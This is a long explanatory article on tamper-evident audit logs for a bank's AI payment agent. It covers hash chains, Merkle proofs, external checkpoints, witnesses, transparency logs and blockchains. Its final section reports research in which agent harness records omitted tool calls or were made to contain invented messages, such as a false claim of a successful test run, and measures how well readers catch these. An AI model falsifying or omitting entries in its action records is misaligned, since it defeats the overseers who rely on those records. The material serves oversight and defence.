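The method also assumes that the machine was trustworthy at the start. A bank that planned to rewrite its records could secretly keep $A_1$, and an administrator with access to both machines could alter the log without breaking any cryptography. Anyone who can check the codes can also forge them, so a supervisor who held $A_1$ could be accused of altering the log herself.

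Ordinary signatures avoid that last problem. Each morning the gate could create eight pairs of keys, one for each working hour, and give the public keys to people who don't run it. It would erase each private key when its hour ended. An intruder who broke in at 14:20 could re-sign the entries written since 14:00 but not earlier ones.

A gate that is always online has the simpler option of sending each entry to the trusted machine immediately after writing it. Schneier and Kelsey point out that their method is unnecessary if the logging machine has a fast, reliable link for doing this. They had in mind devices such as electronic wallets, which only occasionally contact a bank. A payment gate in a data centre can probably send copies all day, and would need evolving keys mainly for periods when the link was down.

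### A Merkle tree over the same entries

To check a single old entry in a chain, a supervisor has to start from the latest hash and work through every entry in between. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the average proof at 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes.

In a Merkle tree, the software hashes each entry separately and then joins the hashes in pairs until only one is left, the root. The entry hashes at the bottom are called leaves. With the toy function, a leaf is the entry's content joined to zero. The leaf for entry 2 is $7 \times 31 = 217$, which leaves 23. The four entries give this tree:

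```
                 10                    root
           /            \
         4                69           branches
      /     \          /      \
    77       23      84        57      leaves
  entry 1  entry 2  entry 3  entry 4
```

The left branch comes from $3 \times 77 + 7 \times 23 = 392$, which leaves a remainder of 4. Real trees also put one label in front of leaves and another in front of branches before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a branch as an entry.

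If the employee changes entry 2 from 31 to 41, its leaf becomes 93, the branch above becomes 9 and the root becomes 25. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* uses a similar tree of four records to explain how any change spreads up to the root. The last entry is protected too, since changing it from 22 to 32 changes the root to 45. But someone has to keep the old root for comparison, because an administrator can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain.

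**An inclusion proof.** Suppose the supervisor holds the root, 10, and asks for entry 2. The bank gives her the entry along with two hashes, 77 and 69. She does three sums:

- the leaf: $7 \times 31 = 217$, which leaves 23;
- the branch: $3 \times 77 + 7 \times 23 = 392$, which leaves 4;
- the root: $3 \times 4 + 7 \times 69 = 495$, which leaves 10.

The result matches her root, so entry 2 belongs to the log that the root summarises. She hasn't seen the other three entries. If the bank had given her the altered version, she would have got 25.

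The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries that fit. Eleven levels hold 2,048 entries, so a proof for one day of the bank's log, with 2,000 entries, needs at most 11 hashes, or 352 bytes with SHA-256's 32-byte hashes. A million entries, about two years of the bank's log, need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The space saved matters little for one day's log, since all 2,000 leaf hashes take only 64,000 bytes, but it increases quickly as the log grows.

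**A consistency proof.** Suppose the supervisor took a root when the log had three entries. The fourth place was empty, and Crosby and Wallach's design puts a marker there. If the marker is zero, the right-hand branch was $3 \times 84 = 252$, which leaves 58, and the old root was $3 \times 4 + 7 \times 58 = 418$, which leaves 30. Now the log has four entries and the bank presents the root 10. To show that it has only added an entry, it sends the hashes 4, 84 and 57, and she rebuilds both roots:

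| Root | Right-hand branch | Joined with the left-hand branch, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Old, three entries | 84 with the empty marker gives 58 | 4 with 58 gives 30 |
| New, four entries | 84 with 57 gives 69 | 4 with 69 gives 10 |

Both roots depend on the same 4 and 84, so the first three entries are the same in both versions. If the bank had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the left-hand branch would be 9 instead of 4. If the bank sent her 9, she would compute an old root of 45 instead of 30, and if it sent 4, she would not get the bank's new root. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find hashes that pass both checks after an entry has been altered.

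These proofs can be longer than inclusion proofs. Crosby and Wallach give an upper limit of two hashes per level, which would be 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, for the bank's day.

The supervisor's software has to build trees the same way as the bank's. According to a comment in program code from NORDUnet (2014), the Nordic research network, the internet standard RFC 6962 differs from Crosby and Wallach's design only in how it handles trees that aren't full. In the standard, the unpaired leaf 84 would join the 4 directly, and the old root would be 18 instead of 30, so an honest log would fail its consistency check if the bank used one design and the supervisor used the other.

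Once a branch of the tree is full, it never changes. Crosby and Wallach therefore write the tree to write-once storage in a fixed order, so the bank can combine the hardware's protection with the tree's short proofs.

### Proving that a list of refusals leaves nothing out

A supervisor who asks for every refusal in the log needs to know that the bank hasn't held one back. Crosby and Wallach's *Merkle aggregation* lets the supervisor check this by attaching a flag to each leaf and passing it upwards, so that a branch has the flag if any entry below it does. The hashes cover the flags, so nobody can remove one later without changing the root.

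In the four-entry log, entry 2 is the only refusal, so its leaf, the left-hand branch and the root are flagged. The bank gives the supervisor entry 2, the unflagged leaf of entry 1 and the unflagged right-hand branch. She can then confirm, without reading entries 1, 3 and 4, that none of them is flagged as a refusal. For 36 refusals among 2,000 entries, the proof would need a few hundred hashes. Crosby and Wallach suggest labelling each branch with the largest transaction amount below it, so that a bank could prove it had listed every transaction above a given sum.

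The gate has to set the flag correctly when it writes the entry. If it records a refusal as an error, the entry never gets the flag and the search misses it. Crosby and Wallach give no guarantee for entries that nobody audits, so the supervisor should also audit a random sample of unflagged entries.

### How well the checks work and what they cost

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder on simulated logs of 10,000 events. They altered each log at ten positions, eight spread through the interior and two at the end, and then ran the verifier:

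| Change to the log | Plain log | With a hash chain | With a chain and tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Deleted event | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Reordered events | 0% | 100% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The result was 90% because the chain missed the edit at one of the ten chosen positions, the last event, for the same reason that entry 4 was exposed above. An edit at any of the other 9,999 positions would break a link, so the 90% doesn't mean that a chain misses one edit in ten.

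The 100% figure also needs qualifying. The recorder builds a tree after every 100 events, so trees covered all 10,000 events in the test. In a log that is still running, up to 99 recent events would have only the chain. The researchers also injected the changes themselves, in a single run, and gave the verifier the tree's original hashes for comparison. The results show that the software does what the mathematics predicts, but not how it would fare against an intruder who looked for weaknesses or who rebuilt the tree as well. Neither the chain nor the tree detected a second, internally consistent version of the log. Detecting that required a commitment outside the recorder.

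The costs, from the same simulations:

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20 microseconds | 31 microseconds | 272 |
| Structured fields and chain | 48 microseconds | 77 microseconds | 477 |
| The same with a tree | 49 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 |
| Full system | 48 microseconds | 30 milliseconds | 512 |

The paper describes the 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as what the system adds, but its figures show that they are totals. The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes compared with plain logging. The slow cases occur at every hundredth event, when the recorder builds a tree and, in the full system, signs a message to an outside blockchain. When the researchers replayed 38 events from a real coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds to the median.

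At 512 bytes an entry, the bank's log would grow by about one megabyte a day. Logging would add negligible time to a gate's payment check, which already takes several milliseconds. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, a rate at which a full day of the bank's entries would take a little over a second. Signing took 83% of the processing time, so they proposed one signature for every 16 events under heavy load, which would raise the rate to an estimated 17,000 events per second.

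### Running the store without false alarms

Besides inconsistent formatting, several ordinary faults can break a chain without any tampering.

Suppose the bank runs two copies of the gate to handle the load. Both read the hash of entry 840, and both write an entry 841. The chain now has two branches, just as it would if someone had started a rival history. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by passing all events through a single writer, which numbers them in sequence and can mark those that ran at the same time. The marks matter because events aren't always written in the order they happened. The other solution is to give each gate its own chain and keep a list of the chains elsewhere, so that none can disappear unnoticed.

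The bank should replace the gate's signing key from time to time and record the new public key in an entry signed with the old key. It has to keep every old public key for as long as it keeps the entries, because checking software that has only the current key will reject every entry from before the change.

Losing a private signing key is inconvenient, but anyone can still check old entries with the public key. Losing a decryption key is much worse because nobody can read the encrypted entries, even though anyone can still use the hashes to check that they haven't been altered. If someone steals the signing key, they can sign entries with earlier dates even after the bank replaces it. To tell these from genuine entries, the bank needs hashes that someone else recorded before the theft.

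**Clocks.** Keller approved the 4,800-euro payment at 10:19:30, and the gate logged the outcome at 10:19:42. If the approval system's clock had been 30 seconds fast, her approval would be timestamped 10:20:00 and would appear to have been added after the payment. Within one log, staff should use entry numbers to determine the order, because a timestamp records only what a particular clock showed. To compare times between systems, they need to know how far the clocks differ. Schneier and Kelsey describe a procedure in which two logging machines exchange their latest hashes and compare times. If the times disagree, the receiving machine records both and reports an error.

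**Corrections.** If an entry gives the wrong invoice reference, staff should correct it by adding a new entry that identifies the old one and states the correct value, who supplied it and why. The search software should show both entries together, because an investigator who sees only the old one may quote the mistake. The correction raises the day's total from 2,000 entries to 2,001, so the check for two entries per payment must exclude corrections.

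**Backups.** Suppose the log's disk fails at 15:00, at entry 1,500, and staff restore a copy from noon that ends at entry 750. If the gate continues from there, it will write a second, different entry 751. Crosby and Wallach describe the same sequence as an attack, in which a dishonest keeper rolls back the log and abandons the old branch. The bank can avoid a duplicate entry number by resuming at 1,501, with an entry that explains the gap and names who restored the copy. The ledger will show the payments made in those three hours but not the ones the gate refused, so it is better to copy each entry to a second machine as the gate writes it. Backups of the gate should exclude its private keys, since an old copy could contain keys the gate was supposed to have destroyed.

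When a check does fail, the pattern of the failure is often the best clue:

| What the check finds | Likely innocent cause | What would suggest tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry on one side of a date fails | A missing public key, or an update that changed the format | The original bytes and the right key still fail |
| One entry fails | Disk damage that left garbled text | A readable entry with a different amount, payee or result |
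| Two entries have the same number | Two writers, or a restored backup | No record of either, and one branch has disappeared |
| The last entries are missing | A crash before the data reached the disk | The second copy is missing the same entries |
| Every link holds, but the latest hash differs from a copy held elsewhere | A restored backup that nobody recorded | No sign of a restore, and the final entry count is unchanged |

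A skilled administrator would tamper with the last row, so the bank's alarm should check the links and also compare the latest hash with a copy she can't reach.

The verifier that Bindschaedler and colleagues built reports one of three results: verified, tampered or incomplete. For a bank, "mismatch" would be a safer label than "tampered", since a failed hash check shows that the data differ but not who changed them or why. Before anyone repairs the log, staff should copy the failed version and its backups to separate storage, because a repair could erase the evidence needed to tell disk damage from a changed payee.

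## Committing the log to parties outside the firm

Keeping a copy of the latest hash where the administrator can't reach it lets the bank detect tampering by the administrator. It doesn't help a supervisor who distrusts the bank itself, because the bank controls every copy.

Suppose the log begins on Monday 5 October and has 10,000 entries by Friday evening, and the bank wants to hide something that happened on Tuesday. The bank deletes Tuesday's 2,000 entries, renumbers the 6,000 that follow, recomputes their hashes and has the gate sign them again. The log now has 8,000 entries. Every link matches, every signature is valid, and every attempt has exactly one outcome. A supervisor who first sees the log a week later might ask why the agent did nothing on Tuesday, and the bank could answer that it was down for maintenance. The payment system's ledger would contradict that answer, but it couldn't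 expose a deletion limited to Tuesday's 36 refusals.

Help Net Security points out that a witness run by the firm proves the log's integrity only to the firm, not to its customers, so running its own witness wouldn't make the bank more convincing to them.

### What a checkpoint adds

A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's root, its number of entries and the time. Suppose the bank had sent one to its regulator every evening. Tuesday's checkpoint records 4,000 entries. In the shortened log, the first 4,000 entries are Monday's and Wednesday's, so their root differs from the one in the checkpoint. The bank can't produce a consistency proof from Tuesday's checkpoint to the log it now presents. The regulator can therefore show that the bank once signed a checkpoint for a different log.

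The signature prevents the bank from denying that it issued the checkpoint, and prevents the regulator from inventing one to incriminate the bank. Each checkpoint takes up about 112 bytes plus a name for the log, with 8 bytes each for the time and the count, 32 for the root and about 64 for the signature. Eight a day for a year of 250 working days would take up less than a quarter of a megabyte.

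The root alone would have exposed the deletion, but the count helps people compare checkpoints. An honest log's root changes with every new entry, so two people with different roots and no counts may have received them at different times. If both checkpoints give 4,000 entries and the roots differ, the bank has signed two incompatible logs. The count also shows how much is missing if the bank later loses the whole log.

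In some designs, the root doesn't determine the number of entries. When a batch doesn't fill the tree, the recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built repeats the last leaf. With the toy hash from the four-entry log, the first three leaves are 77, 23 and 84. If the log has only those three entries, the recorder repeats 84, which gives a right-hand branch of 64 and a root of 72. A log of four entries whose last entry is an exact copy of the third has the same root. The entry numbers would probably expose the copy, but a count in the checkpoint distinguishes the two logs without anyone opening them.

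A checkpoint protects entries only as they stood when the bank sent it. It does not correct entries that were already false or add actions that the bank never logged.

### Split views and witnesses

A bank that sends checkpoints can still cheat by sending different ones to different people, which is called a split view. In the four-entry log, the root is 10 if entry 2 records a refusal and 25 if it records an error. The bank could send its regulator "4 entries, root 10" and its auditor "4 entries, root 25", and later show each of them the matching log. Both would run every check and find nothing wrong.

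If the bank shows the regulator and the auditor different logs, they can detect it by comparing their checkpoints, without reading any entries. Two checkpoints with the same entry count but different root hashes prove misconduct. If the counts differ, the regulator and the auditor ask the bank for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, which it can't provide if the logs have diverged.

Arranging for people to compare checkpoints is difficult. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes a public log of website certificates and acknowledges that a dishonest log operator could show different histories to different readers. Readers could catch this by exchanging what they have seen, known as gossip, but the specification doesn't define how to do this and therefore has readers treat each log as a trusted third party.

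Witnesses are a more organised solution. A witness is an independent party that countersigns checkpoints, and readers accept only those that enough witnesses have countersigned. It works as follows:

1. The witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed for the bank's log.
2. The bank sends a new checkpoint with a consistency proof from the old one.
3. The witness signs only if the proof holds, and then remembers the new checkpoint instead.

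The witness never sees the entries and stores almost nothing. An honest witness that has signed "4 entries, root 10" will refuse to sign "4 entries, root 25".

How many witnesses the bank would have to corrupt depends on how many signatures readers require. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses and a checkpoint needs $k$ signatures. Two conflicting checkpoints need $2k$ signatures between them, so at least $2k - n$ witnesses must have signed both. With three witnesses and two required signatures, one corrupt witness is enough. If readers require all three signatures, the bank has to corrupt all three witnesses, but one offline witness then holds up every checkpoint. Five witnesses with four required signatures is a reasonable compromise, because the bank has to corrupt three and one can be offline.

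### The regulator, an auditor or a timestamping authority

The simplest option is for the bank to send each checkpoint to a mailbox at the regulator, whose software stores it. This costs almost nothing, and the checkpoints survive if the bank goes bankrupt. Others have to trust the regulator to keep the checkpoints safe and release them when needed. A supplier in a dispute with the bank, for example, can't check the log unless the regulator shares them. If the bank also sends the checkpoints to its auditor, there is a second copy, and the regulator and auditor can compare their copies.

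A timestamping authority is a service that certifies that some data existed at a certain time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the standard procedure. The bank sends the hash of its checkpoint. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token. Anyone with the checkpoint, the token and the authority's certificate can later verify that the checkpoint existed at that time.

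This prevents backdating. If the bank rewrites its October log in November, it can't get an October token for the new version. It does not prevent the bank from preparing two versions in October. The authority is not allowed to examine the hash beyond checking its length, or to name the requester in the token. On Friday evening the bank could therefore get genuine tokens for both the log of 10,000 entries and the log of 8,000, and decide later which log to present. To rule this out, the bank has to give each checkpoint to someone when it gets the token.

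A thief who steals the authority's key can backdate new tokens, so nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including old ones. To guard against this, Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities or having the authority keep a record of every token it issues. If an authority closes without losing its key, its old tokens remain valid only if the notice revoking its certificate gives the reason. Keys also have a limited lifetime, so a bank that keeps logs for many years must get its old tokens stamped again.

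### Certificate Transparency

The longest experience with public logs comes from Certificate Transparency. A website certificate assures a browser that it has reached the real google.com. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates, and they sometimes issue one to the wrong person. Since RFC 6962 appeared in 2013, they have been able to submit certificates to public append-only logs, where domain owners can look for certificates they didn't order. Logging doesn't stop a certificate from being issued to the wrong person, so owners have to watch the logs and act on what they find.

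In the best-known case, from September 2015, Google used Certificate Transparency logs to discover that a Symantec brand had issued a test certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec first counted 23 such test certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then reported another 164, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Symantec's low first count is a reason for supervisors to be cautious about accepting a bank's own account of its mistakes.

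Logs have also failed by accident. In 2021 a single flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware fault, corrupted one hash in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert. The log had already signed a root that included the bad hash. Since nobody can find a certificate to fit a given hash, the entries could never match the signed root again, and DigiCert had to stop adding to the log. Websites were largely unaffected because their certificates carried evidence from more than one log. The bank can guard against the same accident by recomputing each root from the stored entries before it signs a checkpoint.

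The original design can also delay detection. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. The log may also present a checkpoint as old as this delay. As Laurie and colleagues note, someone could therefore use a bad certificate for up to twice the delay before anyone could find it in the log. If the bank promised to include every entry within an hour and could show an hour-old checkpoint, a reader might have to wait two hours to see a suspicious payment.

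Version 2.0 of the Certificate Transparency standard officially replaced the first version in 2021, but most log operators stayed with the old one. The more important change has been Sunlight, a design that publishes a log as static files, which are cheap to store and easy to copy. A Sunlight log also adds a certificate to its tree before it replies, so readers no longer have to rely on a promise that the certificate will be added later. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, a post from Chrome's Certificate Transparency team, encouraged people to experiment with the prototype logs and warned them to expect some problems. Let's Encrypt, a large free certification authority, later announced that it would take its older logs offline by the end of February 2026.

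Under Certificate Transparency, major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, so a certification authority can't skip the logs and still issue certificates that work in those browsers. The bank has no such check on its payments unless it builds one, for example by having the payment system reject any payment without a receipt from an outside log.

### The SCITT architecture

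SCITT, the architecture behind the draft on refusals by image generators, became an IETF standard in June 2026 as RFC 9943. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a generalisation of Certificate Transparency. The paper's examples come from software supply chains, such as a supplier's signed list of a program's components, but a signed checkpoint from a bank would also fit the architecture.

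Before the transparency service registers a checkpoint, it checks the bank's signature and applies its published policy on what to accept. Unlike the old certificate logs, it must add the checkpoint to its log before it releases the receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can verify the receipt offline. If the contents are sensitive, the bank can register a hash of the checkpoint instead. It can also register the same checkpoint with several services and attach all the receipts.

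Registration proves only that the bank made the statement. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a firm can make false statements and can choose which of its statements to register. The bank could register its checkpoints on good days and not on bad ones, so noticing the gaps still requires someone to know how many checkpoints to expect.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an individual draft due to expire on 15 October 2026, applies the architecture to agents. Under the draft, the firm registers a record of every consequential action with an independent custodian instead of sending occasional checkpoints. The custodian accepts a record only if its number and previous hash follow from the last one, and only within 300 seconds of its capture. That would shrink the unprotected period to about five minutes but send far more traffic to the custodian.

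The draft's permitted outcomes are completed, failed, partially completed, reversed and pending confirmation. It has no code for refused actions, so the 36 refusals at this bank would have no obvious place in the custodian's log.

SCITT doesn't guarantee that two readers see the same version of a log, although Emirdag also claims that it does. The standard requires a transparency service to keep a single history, but it leaves the security of each type of log to other documents. One type it supports uses the Certificate Transparency tree, which comes with a warning about split views. A receipt shows that the checkpoint is in one version of the service's log. To find out whether there is another version, readers still have to compare what they received.

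Emirdag is more careful about collusion. If the firm and the custodian work together, they can invent, suppress or change records, which the draft calls the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system. The firm can make collusion harder by registering with a second service that has different owners.

If the bank chooses a service now, it may have to adapt its software later, because the software interface for these services, described in *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), was still a draft in May 2026.

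### A public blockchain and what it costs

A public blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers maintain and none can rewrite alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues use one to store the root of each batch of events from their recorder. After every 100 events, the recorder sends a transaction to a small program on the chain. The program stores the root, a link to the previous root, the batch number, the sender's address and the time, but not the events themselves, which are kept off the chain.

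They measured the computation that each transaction needed by sending 100 of them to a test network. The average was 91,800 units of gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for work. They then multiplied by assumed prices, taking 30 gwei per unit of gas on Ethereum (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and 2,500 dollars per ether:

$$91{,}800 \times 30 \times 10^{-9} \times 2{,}500 = 6.885 \text{ dollars per transaction.}$$

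Committing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would take 1,000 transactions and cost 6,885 dollars. On a second-layer chain, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, the total would fall to 2.30 dollars at an assumed gas price of 0.01 gwei.

The totals differ by a factor of 3,000 because the two assumed gas prices do. Real gas prices vary widely, and the researchers call their dollar figures illustrative. They tested on Base Sepolia, a practice version of a chain that also charges a fee for publishing data on Ethereum, and their calculation leaves out that fee. The true cost on a second-layer chain is therefore likely to be somewhat higher than 2.30 dollars, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to matter to the bank, which takes fifty working days to log 100,000 entries.

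### How often to commit

Until the bank sends the next checkpoint, it can rewrite any entry since the last one without an outsider noticing. With 2,000 entries a day and a checkpoint every hour around the clock, an average of about 83 entries are unprotected at the close of each hour:

$$2{,}000 \div 24 \approx 83.$$

But this agent works an eight-hour day, so 250 entries are exposed at the end of each working hour and none at night. The table gives the number of exposed entries just before each checkpoint, along with yearly blockchain costs for 250 working days at the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed.

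| Checkpoint | Exposed entries | Checkpoints a year | Ethereum | Second-layer chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 2,000 | 250 | $1,721 | $0.57 |
| Hourly | 250 | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| Every 10 minutes | 42 | 12,000 | $82,620 | $27.54 |
| Every minute | 4 | 120,000 | $826,200 | $275.40 |

Hourly checkpoints are probably frequent enough for the bank. A firm usually has a reason to rewrite its log only after it discovers a problem, and it is likely to discover a fraudulent payment days after making it, when a supplier complains. Even a checkpoint every minute comes too late if a program alters entries as soon as they arrive.

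Hourly checkpoints leave a predictable gap. A dishonest employee could make a payment at 10:01 and have 59 minutes to cover it up. The bank can close part of this gap by sending an extra checkpoint after every payment over, say, 50,000 euros.

The recorder commits after a fixed number of entries, so commitments take longer when the agent is less active. The researchers modelled one event per second, so a batch of 100 filled in 100 seconds. At the bank it would take 24 minutes, and a batch that was half full at closing time would stay open until the next morning. On a public chain, competitors would also be able to tell how busy the agent was from the timing of the transactions. A fixed schedule avoids both problems, provided the bank publishes only a hash of each checkpoint and gives the count to the regulator privately.

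### Whether the bank needs a blockchain

With hourly checkpoints, the options compare as follows:

| Place | Whom one must trust | Cost | Who can verify | If the bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator or auditor | The recipient | Almost nothing | The recipient, and anyone it helps | The recipient still has the checkpoints |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and key | Low | Anyone with the checkpoint and token | Tokens survive only if someone else has copies |
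| Transparency log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Low, if a suitable log accepts the bank | Anyone with the checkpoint, proof and public keys | Checkpoints survive in the log and its copies |
| SCITT service | The service, unless others compare its history | Whatever the provider charges | Anyone with the checkpoint, receipt and public key | The service still has its record |
| Public blockchain | The network, to keep running and not reverse its history | About $5 a year on a second-layer chain, or $13,770 on Ethereum | Anyone with the checkpoint who knows the bank's address | The commitment stays on the chain |

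None of these places keeps the log itself, so the bank needs a separate arrangement for copies of the entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets strangers settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand whom to trust. Suppose the bank's agent asks an agent at a logistics company in another country to release a shipment, and the two firms later disagree about who authorised it. They have no common regulator, and neither trusts the other's auditor. If the log's root is on a public chain, both firms can check the log against it.

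However, their experiment doesn't show that a blockchain is necessary. They tested five versions of the recorder, and only the one with a blockchain allowed neutral verification. The other four sent nothing outside the firm, so they could hardly have allowed it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test timestamps or other alternatives, which they compared only through analysis.

Using a blockchain also requires more prior agreement than the argument suggests. A reader has to know which address on the chain belongs to the bank, and the recorder's operator announces this separately. If the bank gave one address to the regulator and another to the logistics company, it could keep a different history at each. Someone trustworthy, such as a regulator, would have to publish the official address. A firm whose regulator can do this could usually send its checkpoints to that regulator instead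 of using a blockchain.

The researchers accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have already agreed on an auditor. A bank with a known supervisor is in a similar position, so it should send hourly checkpoints to the regulator and the auditor and have the two compare them automatically. Adding a second-layer chain would cost very little in fees, but staff would have to look after another secret key and a cryptocurrency account. That seems worthwhile only if the agent regularly deals with firms outside the regulator's reach.

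The best argument against relying on the regulator is that it may not be neutral. If it approved an agent that then lost customers' money, both the regulator and the bank might prefer a log that made them look better. An outside witness or a public chain would protect customers against tampering by either one.

### Late and missing checkpoints

Suppose the bank discovers at 10:40 that its agent paid a fraudster at 10:20, and the next checkpoint is due at 11:00. The bank reports a network fault, rewrites the entry, and sends a valid checkpoint at 13:00. Every later check will succeed. The delay is the only outward sign that something may have happened, and it left 750 entries open to undetected changes instead of 250.

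The bank has to send checkpoints even when it has nothing new to report, so that a delay stands out. Under Certificate Transparency, a log that receives no submissions for a whole merge delay must sign the same root again with a new timestamp. The bank should do the same at night and on holidays, so that a missing checkpoint always means a fault or a decision not to send one. When the bank retires the agent, it should send a last checkpoint, labelled as final, so that nobody can add entries afterwards unnoticed.

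Bindschaedler and colleagues also list deliberate delay among the limits of their system and say that catching it requires an outside monitor. They suggest that firms could one day put up a deposit that anyone who proves fraud can claim, which would give strangers a reason to check. Until something like that exists, a public chain may go unchecked.

The regulator's software can check each of the bank's checkpoints by verifying the signature, confirming that the count has not fallen, and checking a consistency proof from the previous checkpoint. It also raises an alarm if no checkpoint arrives within 15 minutes of the hour. A regulator with 100 such banks would receive 2,400 checkpoints a day, which a computer can easily process, but a member of staff has to answer the alarms. The auditor's software should run the same checks, though the auditor may be slower to complain because the bank pays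 it.

When a checkpoint is late, the regulator should ask for the reason and treat the entries from the gap as unprotected. She can check those entries against the payment system's ledger and any complaints from suppliers. One late checkpoint a month is probably an ordinary network fault, but three late checkpoints that each coincide with a disputed payment would justify an inspection.

The fault may also be at the regulator's end, and an honest bank needs a way to prove it. If the regulator's server is down at 11:00, the bank can have a timestamping authority stamp the checkpoint, then deliver the checkpoint and its timestamp token when the server returns. The token shows that this version of the log existed at 11:00, and the auditor's copy of the same checkpoint shows that the bank wasn't keeping a second version.

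## Finding actions the log leaves out

Hashes and checkpoints protect only the entries in the log. If the bank's agent makes a payment that neither the harness nor the gate records, the hashes stay the same and the entry counts don't fall.

### Why a log can't prove its own completeness

Zhao's comparison of the two versions of March implies that a better log format would not fix this. The bank's log is the same whether the agent made 960 payments or also made a 961st by a route that leaves no entry, so no sound rule based on the log alone can show that it is complete. Signatures, more frequent checkpoints and extra witnesses don't help, because they all depend on the same entries.

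A record from outside the agent's team can support a claim that the log is complete only if the extra payment would have changed that record. The mail gateway's log, for example, is independent of the payment agent, but it would look the same with 960 payments or 961.

Auditors often accept a small risk of error from a sample instead of requiring a test that is never wrong, but that looser standard doesn't help here. If the supervisor draws 50 payments at random from the log, she can't draw one that the log doesn't contain. She has to start from another source and trace each payment back into the log. Zhao points out that financial auditors test completeness this way, for instance by starting from confirmations sent by third parties.

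### Sixteen frameworks with a single writer

Few agents come with such a source. *Hearsay*, by Dai and colleagues, audited sixteen open-source frameworks for coding agents, including OpenAI's codex and Google's gemini-cli, and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log that the framework itself writes, and one of these adds a checksum that it computes over its own log. The other thirteen keep no such log.

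A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the last. The human annotators checked only other properties of the frameworks, where they agreed with the model on 26 of 33 verdicts, just below the researchers' 80% threshold. The finding therefore depends on models' reading of the code, but a whole second record would be hard for two models to overlook. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

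A log with a single writer can omit refused calls, as SWE-agent's did. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. The model had sent 21 of these in batches, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and the researchers could not explain the other two. SWE-agent reported both kinds of rejection in its next message to the model, but someone reading the record later wouldn't have that information. If the bank's harness dropped calls at the same rate, it would lose about 90 of 1,000 proposals before they reached the gate.

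The fault seems unusual. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. But nothing in a record shows whether it is one of the 33.

### How much a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues tested whether close readers of a log would notice a gap or other alteration, using 115 records of coding tasks. They changed each record in one place by removing a message, rewriting one or adding an invented one. They refined the changes until a model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, little better than guessing. Each reader then saw one version at a time and judged whether someone had altered it.

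| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered records, so Claude's result is the best of the four. Even Claude's result would be hard to use, because if one daily log in a hundred had been altered, fewer than one in ten of the logs it flagged would be altered ones.

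Omissions are harder to notice than inventions because they may leave nothing to see. Claude flagged 66% of the invented messages but only 39% of the omissions, and people did worse on both. The researchers also gave Claude the records from the 28 runs in which they had made aider write false records, all of which had passed aider's own hash check. When asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude flagged all 14 that contained an invented sentence. That sentence claimed a successful test run, but the records contained no test output. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but it also flagged 5 of 13 honest records from the same harness.

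In 74% to 91% of runs, the three models could still use the records to correctly name the fault the agent had been fixing, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. But the models overrated their evidence. Claude labelled 87% of its citations as resting on more than the agent's own words, but only 69% did according to a mechanical check of who wrote each passage. The other two models were off by 46 and 55 percentage points. A supervisor who uses a model to read the bank's log should therefore not also let the model decide which entries to trust.

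### A log outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second writer. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so the researchers recorded what happened at both points, in a log that the harness couldn't change. One part recorded every request to the model and every reply. The other recorded the programs that ran, their exit codes and the files that changed. (An exit code is the number a program returns to signal success or failure.)

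Software then checked the outside log and the harness's record for messages that appeared in only one of them. A message missing from the harness's record is an omission, and one missing from the outside log is an invention or a rewrite.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| First set of runs, with the originals for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
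| New records, read one at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named in advance |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

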